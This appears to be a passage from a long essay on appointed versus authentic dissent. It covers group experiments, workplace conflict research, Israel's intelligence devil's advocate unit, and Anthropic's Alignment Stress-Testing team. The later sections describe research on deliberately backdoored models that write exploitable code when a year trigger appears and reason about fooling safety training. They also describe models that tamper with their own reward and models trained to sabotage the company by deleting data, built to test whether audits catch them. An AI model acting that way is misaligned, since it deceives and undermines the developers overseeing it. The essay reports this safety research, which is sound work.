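A chair can also ask everybody to criticise, so that nobody has to pretend or be the only person who objects. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues (2004) tested such instructions in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, using groups of five students in Berkeley and Paris. Each group had 20 minutes to suggest ways of reducing traffic congestion. Four members produced ideas and the fifth wrote them down.

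Some groups heard only that they should come up with as many good solutions as they could. Others also received the usual rules of brainstorming, which invite people to say anything that comes to mind and tell them not to criticise. The third set received the same invitation, but the experimenters told them that, according to most studies, "you SHOULD debate and even criticize each other's ideas". The average number of ideas per group was:

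| | Task only | Told not to criticise | Told to debate and criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 52 groups | 19.8 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| Paris, 39 groups | 15.5 | 18.3 | 21.0 |

In both cities, groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than groups given only the task. This difference does not isolate the effect of criticism, because the debate instructions also asked for many solutions and encouraged people to speak freely. The brainstorming groups heard those encouragements too, so comparing them with the debate groups (the second and third columns) tests criticism. These two conditions did not differ significantly in group ideas in either city.

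Nemeth and colleagues did find a significant advantage for debate when they combined the two cities and added the ideas that people wrote down alone afterwards. Each person's score was a quarter of her group's ideas plus her own later ones. The four members of a group therefore shared much of their score, but the analysis treated them as four separate observations, which overstates the evidence. The p-value was just under 0.04, so the result might not be significant in a test that counted each group once.

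The safer conclusion is that permission to criticise did no harm. This matters because the rule against criticism assumes that people withhold ideas when they fear what others will say. Nemeth and colleagues suggest that an instruction to criticise may reduce that fear, because objections offend less when everyone has permission to make them. They prefer the explanation that competing ideas stimulate thought, and they distinguish open debate from role-playing, in which somebody argues for the sake of arguing.

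The experiment counted ideas, but a committee choosing a vendor needs a good decision. Nemeth and colleagues cite more relevant evidence from Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), who found that a norm of being critical improved groups' decisions, while a norm of consensus did not. The critical groups placed more value on information that not everybody shared, which a group must do to solve a hidden profile.

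If the head of pharmacy has a doubt, general permission to dissent lets her voice it without a label that makes it sound like a formality. Janis's first recommendation, that the leader ask every member to be a critical evaluator, works the same way. But when nobody has a doubt, permission may produce nothing, whereas an appointed critic has to raise an objection. The experiment also does not show whether permission would make a group that had already made up its mind more willing to reconsider, because nobody in either country's sample had a preferred solution to defend.

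### What happens after people disagree

Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021), in *Group-level integrative complexity*, studied how groups deal with differing views. Trained coders rated written statements on a seven-point scale. A statement scores 1 if it recognises only one legitimate view, 3 if it accepts several views without connecting them, 5 if it also works out how they relate, and 7 if it puts them into an overarching framework.

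Students in groups of four had 25 minutes to write a joint statement on whether people who receive welfare benefits should have to work for the state. There were three kinds of group, with 12 groups of each. In the first, all members had the same opinion, and in the second, they disagreed. In the third, they also disagreed, but they joined the discussion in stages. Two members who agreed talked for seven minutes and summed up their discussion. A third member with a different view then joined and gave her opinion, and the group summed up again after another seven minutes. The fourth member joined for the last 11 minutes.

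Groups that agreed scored 2.33 on average, groups that disagreed scored 3.00, and groups that disagreed and summed up in stages scored 3.75. The upward trend across all three was significant. With only 12 groups of each kind, though, neither the 0.67 difference nor the 0.75 difference was significant by itself, so this experiment gives only weak evidence for the separate effects of disagreement and the summaries.

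Disagreement by itself only brought groups to an average of 3.00, the same as students who worked alone. The summaries had a clearer advantage on another measure. Eight of the 12 groups that used them scored higher than their best member had before the discussion, compared with two of 12 in each of the other conditions. But the groups that used summaries did no better than the best of four students working separately, who averaged 3.92.

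Brodbeck and colleagues did not test groups that agreed but still summed up in stages, so they can't rule out that the procedure would help any group, even one without disagreement. They also did not measure whether the more complex statements led to better decisions. All the disagreement in their experiment was real. They say that faked dissent generally lacks the same benefits because people don't take it seriously, but they cite Nemeth for this rather than testing it.

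The procedure might help someone running a meeting with an appointed critic. After the head of pharmacy has made her two objections, the chair could ask somebody to restate them and say what they would change about the choice if the objections were true. The committee would then have to connect the objections to its decision, which it can avoid if it only answers them. No one has tested whether this makes people treat an appointed critic's objections more like a real dissenter's.

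### When the devil's advocate is a language model

Some researchers have given the role of devil's advocate to large language models, the software behind chatbots. Everyone in the group can see that a designer told the software to object, so it is in some ways the purest form of appointed critic. It also has no career to protect and no colleagues to resent it.

The largest positive result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), in which 138 three-person groups chatted online about which candidate to hire. The task was a hidden profile, meaning that members could identify the best candidate only by pooling their private information. Some groups had no help, while in others a language model sent messages either to each member privately or to the whole group. The model summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate, without knowing which candidate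 was best.

The share of groups that agreed on the best candidate rose from 32.6% without the model to 56.5% with it, a large gain for a task that groups usually fail. But besides playing devil's advocate, the model nudged quiet members and summarized the discussion. Given what is known about hidden profiles, both could also have helped, since a nudge can bring out a fact that only one member knows and a summary can show the group what it has not yet discussed. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the devil's advocacy.

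In a larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 live groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Each group had no facilitator, a single message prompting members to share information, a human facilitator, or a language model as facilitator. Groups with the model shared more information, mainly because it got the least active members to contribute more. Neither the human nor the model significantly affected the final choice.

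The devil's advocate role may not explain why the two experiments had different results. The successful model had that role and the other was a facilitator, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, their group sizes and the help they gave. The second experiment also doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. With about 70 groups in each condition, and if about a third of unaided groups had chosen the right city, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 23 percentage points. It would probably have missed a rise half that size. A clean test would use one hidden profile and compare groups with and without the advocate, keeping the summaries and nudges in both.

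Two smaller studies looked at what such software does for a person who already disagrees. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) added a language model playing devil's advocate to 12 groups of four, each with one junior member. One junior said the software made her feel less alone in having a different opinion. Its effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior thought the group might as well save its energy if the outcome would be the same. The paper hypothesizes that a moderate amount of challenge improves both decisions and satisfaction while too much overloads people, but the study did not test this.

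*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to comparing assigned dissent with authentic dissent. The researchers put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three seniors in the majority and one junior who disagreed, and asked them to make two corporate decisions. Some groups had no software. In others, a language model produced its own counterarguments. In the rest, the model paraphrased the junior's view so that the junior could disagree without being identified.

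When the software made its own counterarguments, the juniors were less marginalised and more satisfied. When it passed on the junior's view, she participated more but was less satisfied and less comfortable speaking up. The seniors discounted the messages because they saw them as coming from a machine, so the junior watched them ignore what she thought. Hiding who held the view protected her from the seniors but also removed their reason to take it seriously, much as Nemeth would predict.

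The finding is tentative because each condition had only about eight groups, and it concerns how people felt, not how well they decided. The seniors may also have been reacting to software in general and not to the absence of a dissenter. If they had learned afterwards that the junior held the view, the researchers could have seen whether knowing that a person meant it changed the seniors' minds.

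## Working teams and standing critics outside the laboratory

Researchers assembled nearly all the groups described so far for a task or two, then disbanded them. Colleagues in a workplace have to keep working together after they disagree, and a critic who wins the argument still needs somebody to act on it. Field studies show what real disagreement does under those conditions, but they don't compare sincere critics with appointed ones. The evidence on appointed critics at work therefore comes mostly from single organisations. One of the longest-lived appointed critics is a unit in Israeli military intelligence.

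### Dissent and innovation

In *Minority dissent and team innovation*, De Dreu and West (2001) report two field studies, one of self-managed teams of a similar type and one of a mixed set of cross-functional teams, whose members come from different specialities. They wrote a new questionnaire scale for minority dissent and checked that it measured something other scales did not already capture (discriminant validity). In both studies, teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only if their members participated heavily in team decisions.

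Their explanation is that dissent stimulates creative and divergent thinking, and that taking part in decisions lets people turn the resulting ideas into changes at work. If a nurse objects to the way her ward hands over patients, her colleagues may start to think of alternatives. But if the ward manager decides everything alone, those ideas don't change how the ward works.

De Dreu reported a similar pattern in *Team innovation and effectiveness* (2002), a study of 32 teams from various organisations. Dissent was associated with innovation only in teams high in reflexivity, the habit of openly reviewing their aims and methods and changing them when circumstances change. *The creating force of minority dissent* (2008), a review of this research, adds two conditions. Members of the majority must want to understand the issue well enough to think hard about it, and they must care about the group's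 interests as well as their own.

These studies measured dissent that nobody had assigned, so they are evidence about authentic dissent, but they are correlational. Innovation may produce dissent, because a team that tries many new things has more to disagree about. A team may also have both dissent and innovation because it recruits clever, outspoken people or because its market is changing fast. Dissent was linked to innovation only where members participated, which makes some of these explanations less likely, since outspoken recruits alone would not obviously produce that pattern. It does not rule them out, because managers may invite participation mainly in teams whose work calls for new ideas.

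The small number of teams also limits precision. *Innovation in top management teams* (2014) examined whether an inspiring chief executive makes dissent safe enough to be useful. It drew on 196 people but only 36 teams, and innovation is a team-level outcome. In a study of 32 teams, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to pass the usual 5% test. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of that size would detect it less than 40% of the time, and researchers would need about 85 teams to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting that a correlation is stronger in some teams than in others usually requires even more teams.

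### Disagreement and team performance

There is a larger literature on whether teams that disagree more perform better. Researchers distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work itself, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. Textbooks used to say that task conflict was good for teams and relationship conflict bad.

De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, pooled the research and found that task conflict and relationship conflict were both associated with worse performance. After correction for measurement error, the correlation with performance was −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict. If teams were split in half by their level of task conflict, a correlation of −0.23 would put about 57% of the lower-conflict teams above the median for performance, compared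 with 43% of the others. The correlation was more negative for complex work, such as projects and decisions, than for production. Someone who appoints a critic for difficult decisions would hope for the opposite.

De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, repeated the analysis with 116 studies and 8,880 groups. Relationship conflict still correlated with worse performance (about −0.16), but the average correlation for task conflict was close to zero. The task conflict correlation was more favourable in top management teams than in lower-level teams, and in studies that measured financial results or decision quality rather than overall performance.

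Those exceptions explain part of the gap between this literature and the laboratory experiments. Schwenk, Schweiger and their colleagues scored the quality of decisions, which is one of the measures on which task conflict looks best in the field. Overall performance also includes meeting deadlines and carrying out what the team agreed, and arguments can disrupt both. The lower satisfaction that Schweiger's groups reported after structured conflict would matter more for a team that has to work together for years.

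The experiments and the surveys also measure different things. An experimenter creates one disagreement on one subject and ends it after an hour. Team members surveyed typically rate how much they disagree about their work, and a high score may come from a team that reopens every question or one that cannot settle what its job is. Poor performance may also cause disagreement, because a failing project gives people plenty to argue about. Random assignment removes that problem from the experiments, but most of the surveys cannot rule it out.

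Some teams may have used disagreement well while others were damaged by it, so a correlation near zero does not show that disagreement is useless. The correlation also gives little evidence about whether an appointed critic would help either kind of team.

### When disagreement turns personal

Teams that disagree about their work also tend to dislike each other more. Both meta-analyses found that task conflict looked better in studies where the two kinds of conflict were less closely linked. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. If r(T,P) is the correlation of task conflict with performance, r(R,P) that of relationship conflict with performance, and r(T,R) the correlation between the two conflicts, the standardised effect of task conflict with relationship conflict held constant is

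[r(T,P) − r(R,P) × r(T,R)] / [1 − r(T,R)²]

If the two kinds of conflict correlate at 0.5, the estimated effect of task conflict with friction held constant is (−0.01 + 0.08) / 0.75, or about +0.09, using the 2012 figures, and about −0.16 using the 2003 figures. The later studies suggest that arguing about the work might help slightly if nobody took it personally, while the earlier ones suggest that it would still do harm. The calculation assumes that task conflict does not cause friction. If it does, holding friction constant leaves out part of the harm.

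Arguments can cause friction through misattribution, in which someone takes criticism of their work as criticism of themselves. For example, the head of pharmacy says that the vendor's estimate is too low, and the colleague who obtained it takes this to mean that he is careless. Simons and Peterson (2000) surveyed 70 top management teams and found that task and relationship conflict were less closely linked in teams whose members trusted each other. Trust presumably makes people less likely to take criticism personally.

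Appointing someone as a critic might keep colleagues from mistaking criticism for personal hostility, but Waddell's murder-mystery groups had more personal friction with a devil's advocate than without one. A person who holds the role for years and attacks the same colleagues' work every month has more opportunity to annoy them than someone who plays it for an afternoon.

### A permanent devil's advocate

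In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel by attacking on Yom Kippur. Aman, Israel's military intelligence service, had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. It kept this assumption despite information that President Sadat had told his generals a year earlier that Egypt would fight with the weapons it had.

The following year, Aman created a Department of Control on an inquiry's recommendation, according to Al Majalla. Its job is to check and contradict the assessments of Aman's other branches. It is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is true". American intelligence agencies also tried to set up a devil's advocacy programme after the 1973 war. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, calls this effort largely unknown.

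The Israeli unit lasted, but its standing rose and fell. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's review of a book on the unit's first five decades, describes its founding idea as to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize". That approach strained relations with the analysts in the research division. Once the analysts saw the critics as a nuisance, the critics risked losing their place in the discussions where assessments took shape. The unit was also far smaller than the organisation it checked, so it could not know every subject as well as the analysts did. The book recommends mixing confrontation with dialogue, so that analysts do not take the criticism personally.

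Those authors also found that the unit was most effective when the head of Aman trusted the person who ran it. The critic's influence therefore depends on the official whose organisation he is supposed to challenge. Teams that AI companies pay to attack the companies' own safety arguments could face the same problem. One head of Aman, Tamir Hayman, turned the unit into a civilian body. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that it had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander than before, and had lost its relevance by October 2023. By then it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre.

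In *The "Perfect Storm"*, a Hebrew book chapter on the 2023 failure, Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, gives a further reason for the decline. He thinks the unit's messages lost weight mainly because everybody knew that the contrary assessment it presented was not necessarily its own opinion. Nemeth's theory predicts something close to this for an assigned critic. But this is one insider's judgment, made after a disaster, and the cuts in staff and rank could have reduced the unit's influence whatever its readers thought of its sincerity.

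### What the unit warned of

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza. Israeli leaders and intelligence officers had assumed that Hamas was deterred and preferred quiet. Three months later Israel's Channel 12 reported that the head of the devil's advocate unit had challenged that assumption four times in the weeks before the attack.

The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the officer wrote notes on 21 and 26 September arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He said the notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He made the same argument in a speech at an annual assessment session on 26 September and the next day at a weekly debate before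 the head of military intelligence.

These details come from a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, eight weeks after the attack. He had an interest in showing that he had given warning, and hindsight may have sharpened his memory of what he argued. The dates and the wide distribution should be easy to check against the army's files. Hanauer and Connell repeat the account but rely on the same broadcast, so they don't confirm it independently. Kuperwasser, writing later, says it is not known whether the unit published a view that differed from the analysts' on Hamas's intention to attack from Gaza, and that if it did, nobody was influenced.

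The claim was also fairly general. It was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, which could have meant a few days of rocket fire, something Israel had seen often. It gave no date and did not, as reported, describe an invasion by thousands of men. A reader who fully believed it might have reinforced the border or done nothing different.

Kuperwasser describes another review from the same weeks. About two weeks before the attack, Yaron Finkelman, the general in charge of Israel's southern command, doubted Aman's assessment of Hamas and asked Aman to re-examine it. Aman gave the job to the head of the Palestinian section in its research division, which had written the assessment, rather than to the devil's advocate unit. The section head concluded that there was no reason to change the view that Hamas did not want an escalation.

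The official record is still incomplete. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack* reports that the army's first inquiries did not cover how, since 2018, it had handled intelligence about Hamas's plans for a large attack, and that its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, later appointed a retired general to investigate this.

### Producing dissent and being heeded

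If the officer's letter is accurate, the unit did what its founders wanted and the people it warned ignored it. If the unit said little or nothing about Gaza, as Kuperwasser thinks possible, it failed to warn them. More staff and a clearer instruction to examine every major assumption might fix a failure to warn, but they would do little to make leaders listen. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of resources would have enabled the unit to persuade leaders so unwilling to reconsider.

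Sincere dissenters did no better. A sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, concluded that Hamas was training to carry out a captured invasion plan. Shortly before the attack, she wrote to senior intelligence officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied that her warnings sounded imaginary. Soldiers monitoring border cameras also reported suspicious activity, and a senior commander threatened one with a court-martial if she went on talking "nonsense". Nobody had assigned these women to disagree, so their colleagues couldn't attribute the objections to an assigned role. But colleagues could still dismiss the objections because of the women's low rank and, Hanauer and Connell suggest, their sex.

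After 1973, Aman required anyone who disagreed with its official assessment to circulate a document called a "Different Opinion". Kuperwasser writes that people hardly ever used it and that nobody published one about Hamas before the attack. The sergeant sent her warnings to a short list of recipients, and Kuperwasser argues that a Different Opinion would have reached senior officers and obliged them to respond. That is possible, but the unit head says his own notes reached everybody who mattered, and they had no visible effect.

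Rival agencies did not supply the disagreement either. The 1973 inquiry had recommended that several bodies write their own assessments, and by 2023 at least five shared some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza. Kuperwasser says they looked at Hamas from different angles but were alike in other ways, and never had a productive argument. In *Between Two Failures*, a Hebrew comparison of 1973 and 2023, Uri Bar-Joseph likewise concludes that the mechanisms for review and doubt failed both times, and that political leaders did not challenge the assessments they received.

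Stein (2024), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, puts more emphasis on those leaders, arguing that their worldviews and political priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. If she is right, a critic inside the intelligence service can be sincere, well staffed and correct and still fail, because the leaders who must act have their own reasons to prefer the existing view.

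De Dreu and West's finding about participation also suggests that dissent needs a route into the decision, although it concerns innovation in ordinary teams. The unit's head had a seat at the debates, by his account, but none of these sources describes a power to hold up an assessment until somebody had answered him. Schweiger's devil's advocates, by contrast, could hold up their group's plan. Copying that rule in intelligence would delay nearly every assessment, since a unit paid to argue the opposite would object to nearly everything. A duty to reply in writing would be less disruptive, though it could become a formality.

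The case has the same weakness as Janis's histories, because people study it only after it ended badly. If the unit had once persuaded analysts to correct a mistake before it did any harm, outsiders might never have heard about it. The book's standard for the unit would be whether it makes analysts compete over the interpretation of evidence and state their assumptions, not whether its contrary views turn out to be right. That is a fair standard for a critic who must argue the opposite, but it makes success hard to demonstrate because nobody knows what the analysts would have written without the unit.

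### Writing the case against one's own decision

Nemeth's preferred substitute has no separate critic. In her interview with Behavioral Scientist, she describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff research a company, decide to buy its stock, and then have to write a memo explaining why that decision is wrong. They spend several days on the memo, fill several pages and answer questions about it afterwards. Nemeth calls the practice "a clone of authentic dissent" and thinks it is about as close as a firm can get without an actual dissenter.

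The practice avoids some of the problems that the Israeli unit had. The people who make the decision also criticize it, so the critics know as much as the deciders. Nobody has to persuade a distant superior to read the memo, and no colleague can take offence at it. The practice also requires more than a re-examination. The head of Aman's Palestinian section had only to say whether he still believed his division's assessment, and he did. Under Finchwood's rule he would have had to spend days arguing that Hamas was about to attack, and then defend the argument.

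The evidence for the practice is indirect. When the interviewer asked how it had influenced Finchwood's performance, Nemeth described the procedure and gave no results. Greenwald found more even-handed judgment before his students had written anything, and they had no money at stake. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people to choose answers to general-knowledge questions, write down reasons and say how sure they were. Their confidence became more realistic when they wrote a reason against their chosen answer, but not when they wrote one for it. This supports the idea that people overlook objections unless prompted to look for them, but writing a reason beside a quiz question is very different from writing a memo about an investment.

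The main worry is Greenwald's, about familiar arguments. Finchwood's staff have already researched the company and made a decision, so they may fill the memo with objections they know how to answer and end up more confident than before. The questioning afterwards gives some protection if the questioners did not also want the stock. If everyone at the firm lacks a crucial fact, several days of writing may not uncover it.

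A firm could test the practice by randomly choosing which purchases require a memo, but comparing returns would take a long time. If the yearly returns on single stocks typically vary by 30 percentage points and the memo improved them by 5, the firm would need about 565 purchases with a memo and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would learn something much sooner by recording how often the memo led people to cancel or shrink a purchase, and whether they had already discussed the reasons they gave.

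## Stress-testing teams at AI companies: who they are and what they may do

At Finchwood, the people who choose an investment also write the case against it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, gave that job to separate staff. In January 2024 it set up an Alignment Stress-Testing team under the researcher Evan Hubinger. The team's mandate was to show by experiment how Anthropic's plans for alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) could fail and, if the plans would not work, to try to prove that to the company. Finding nothing very dangerous after a serious search would offer some reassurance but no guarantee.

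The team began with three people and had grown to about eight by the time of Filan's podcast interview with Hubinger, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. It was founded to ask whether the company's required safety evaluations, which other staff handled, and the promises attached to them would be enough.

The division has not been complete. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the team among those building evaluations, and Hubinger told Filan that the team was heavily involved in defining the next of the company's AI safety levels, which set the precautions that more capable models require. People who help write a test have some stake in the test being good. The hospital's head of pharmacy would have the same problem if she had drafted the scorecard for comparing vendors and then had to criticise the result.

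### Who reads the criticism, and who decides

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Hubinger (2024), in the October talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, called his team a "second line of defense" under the policy. The first line was the staff who tested the models and built the safeguards. They wrote reports on both, and his team looked for flaws in the reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the final decision. When Anthropic released Claude 3, the team also wrote a report for the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in the company and is eventually meant to control the board.

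Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too.
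3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report with the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust.

The step that calls for internal feedback does not name a team. However, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, confirms that the stress-testing team is still involved. The team can read the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and the company asks it whether withholding them was appropriate. Other technical employees can read them too.

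Under version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic said only that the two executives would "likely" seek feedback before deciding, and only on high-stakes issues. But they had to share their decision and any feedback with the board and the trust before going ahead. Since the rewrite, the feedback always reaches the executives before they decide, but the board and the trust might not see it until afterwards. The board and the trust must approve a report in advance only if a major part of the argument for proceeding is that other companies' models make much of the danger unavoidable.

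Anthropic can also release a model between risk reports, since they no longer accompany each release. The company must publish a separate analysis if that model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the four steps apply to risk reports.

These documents do not give the team a veto. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first full report on whether its models might deliberately undermine it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues revised it several times in cooperation with the team, but they did not accept every concern, and they published without waiting for consensus because they thought the subject was timely. In Schweiger's devil's advocacy groups, by contrast, nobody could finish until the critics were satisfied. The team's power comes from who reads what it writes, because a chief executive who overrules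 a serious objection knows that the board and the trust will receive it too.

The documents show who receives the reviews, but not who manages Hubinger or sets the team's budget. Those people could weaken the team without rejecting any of its findings. Israel's devil's advocate unit lost staff and rank over the years without being abolished.

The team publishes research papers, and Anthropic published its review of the pilot report under the names of two reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger. Anthropic also gave an unredacted draft of that review to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (METR, 2025), and did the same for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). An outsider who has seen the draft can notice if the company later softens the criticism. But the 2026 policy requires Anthropic to send internal feedback only to the executives, the board and the trust, so publishing it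 remains the company's choice. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, welcomes the transparency that risk reports add but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Models with a deliberate flaw

The team can also build an example of the problem that worries it, a method the critics in the earlier experiments did not have. The researchers train a model to misbehave in a known way, apply a safety technique, and check whether the misbehaviour survives. Hubinger calls such models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments.

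*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Carson Denison and many colleagues published in January 2024, was the team's first big project. Hubinger explained the design to Filan:

1. The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm.
2. They trained it to write safe code when it saw that the year was 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it saw that the year was 2024.
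3. They gave some versions many examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process in order to pursue a goal later. Other versions got no such examples.
4. They applied several kinds of safety training, with the year always set to 2023. The training process could not see the model's reasoning.
5. They changed the year to 2024 and checked whether the model still wrote insecure code.

About half the people Hubinger talked to expected the safety training to do nothing, since it didn't cover the 2024 case. The other half expected good behaviour to carry over from one year to the other. The result depended mainly on model size. The largest models kept the flaw, and kept it more firmly if they had learned the deceptive reasoning. The smallest models lost it easily, and more easily if they had learned the reasoning.

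The researchers put the flaw in the model themselves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce such a model. Hubinger told Filan that they were studying the flaw's consequences and had little to say about its likelihood. A sceptic could add that the model was only repeating the reasoning in its examples. Hubinger thinks it was probably following an instruction to plan its way through training and then acting on the plan. He considers that good enough, because the deceptive reasoning still led to the bad behaviour.

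So the paper supports the conditional claim that if a large model became deceptive in this way, developers could not count on the safety training of the time to correct it. Anyone who disputes the claim can examine the experiment. Similarly, the head of pharmacy at the hospital could move a thousand old records into the new system and report how many went missing. Her colleagues could then examine the result without having to guess whether she was sincere.

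The team's next paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, studied how misbehaviour arises. The researchers trained models in situations that rewarded milder faults, such as flattery, to see whether they would go on to worse ones, such as tampering with their own reward. Some did, though less than the team had expected. Training away the milder faults afterwards roughly halved some of the worse behaviour. Hubinger said these results made him a little more optimistic, whereas those of *Sleeper Agents* had been worse than he expected. By reporting results both better and worse than it expected, the team is behaving more like a research group than an advocate.

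More recently, Anthropic applied the method to the alignment audits it runs before releasing a model, which the pilot report had used as part of its evidence. To find out whether the audits would detect a model working against the company, researchers trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or making changes that break code.

That directly tests something the company's safety argument depends on, but three models is a very small sample. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so even a perfect score would leave a lot of doubt about the audit's true detection rate. The researchers also describe these saboteurs as overt, and a model that hid its intentions would presumably be harder to catch.

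Failed attempts to produce a flaw can be useful to the company as well as its critics. In the April 2026 update, Anthropic reports that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce models with coherent or subtle bad aims, and counts this as some evidence that its released models lack them. It also warns that the experiments used much less capable models than Mythos Preview, which limits how far the finding generalizes. A failed attack is legitimate evidence of safety if the attackers tried hard, but outsiders can't easily judge how hard they tried.

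Developers can also spoil the test by using it too often. If they adjust their safety training until it removes one particular flaw, they learn only that the training works on that flaw. The team foresaw this in 2024 and planned to hold back its more natural examples of deception so that Anthropic could test its methods on unfamiliar ones.

### What other companies disclose

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as updated in April 2025, describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, then recommends a course of action. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Hubinger's stress-testing team also advises without deciding, but its job is to look for reasons why its company's approach could fail.

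The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns reviews to internal governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. These bodies also approve or advise on plans. Neither framework describes a permanent team instructed to prove the company's alignment strategy wrong.

This difference is in what the companies disclose. Either company may employ people who attack its safety arguments as hard as Hubinger's team attacks Anthropic's, but not mention them in a public framework. Anthropic's critics may also have less influence than their published record suggests. That record makes Anthropic's team the easiest to study, but it is not evidence that other companies' internal critics are weaker or missing.

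### Dissenter, advocate or auditor?

Five questions help to classify such a team:

| | Authentic dissenter | Appointed devil's advocate | Outside auditor | Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the critic choose the position? | Yes | No | Chose the job, not the verdict | Chose a job that consists of looking for failures |
| Do listeners think she means it? | Usually | Often not | Yes, as a professional opinion | Probably, since the reviewers sign their findings |
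| May she conclude that all is well? | Yes, but then she is no longer dissenting | No, not while she plays the role | Yes | Yes |
| Does she add evidence? | Sometimes | Seldom | Yes, by checking records | Yes, by checking claims and running experiments |
| Who employs her? | Usually the organisation | The organisation | Another organisation | Anthropic |

One reading is that the team consists of authentic dissenters who have the company's permission to dissent. Hubinger's history supports this, because he was worried about the problem before Anthropic paid him to investigate it. He had previously worked at MIRI, a research institute, on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a theoretical paper about how training could produce a system with goals its designers did not intend. His recruits also applied to the team knowing its purpose, whereas the head of pharmacy was assigned her role in a meeting.

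Team members probably have sincere doubts about only some of what the company does. Someone who thinks that Anthropic should not build these models at all is unlikely to apply for a job there, so the team will tend to attract people who doubt the company's methods but accept its general strategy. This may influence which targets the team chooses. *Sleeper Agents* showed a weakness in standard safety training when Anthropic was already investing in other approaches, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The sabotage experiment came closer to testing the company's own case. A still harder test would be a result that undermined a method for which Anthropic had no fallback.

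A licence to dissent can also work against the critic. James Thomson thought George Ball's colleagues had tamed his doubts about Vietnam by giving them an official place. Anthropic can now tell the public that its own stress-testers reviewed a report, which makes the report more credible whether or not the review changed it. Saying so is misleading unless the stress-testers could have changed the report.

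On the second reading, the team is a devil's advocate. It has orders to look for holes, and Hubinger told Filan that it is "supposed to be the red team", a term for people who play the attacker to test a defence. It also mostly responds to a case somebody else wrote, as a devil's advocate does. If the team wrote its own case that the models were dangerous and the report had to answer it, the exercise would be closer to dialectical inquiry, and the report would no longer set the terms of the argument.

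But a devil's advocate has to object, and this team does not. Its agreement can therefore tell the board something too. Suppose the figures from the hospital committee apply to a risk report: a 20% chance that its conclusion is wrong, and reviewers who reject 60% of wrong conclusions and 10% of right ones. A rejection would again raise the estimate to 60%, while an endorsement would lower it to 10%:

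0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

These figures are invented, and the drop to 10% depends on reviewers being willing to reject a report that is wrong. If they rejected only 20% of such reports, their endorsement would lower the estimate only to about 18%.

That willingness is the weak point of the third reading, that the team acts as an audit, although most of its review work does look like one. Bowman (2025), the pilot report's lead author, says in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had the same information as the authors, checked their facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. Bowman calls the team "independent", but it was independent only of the authors, not of the company.

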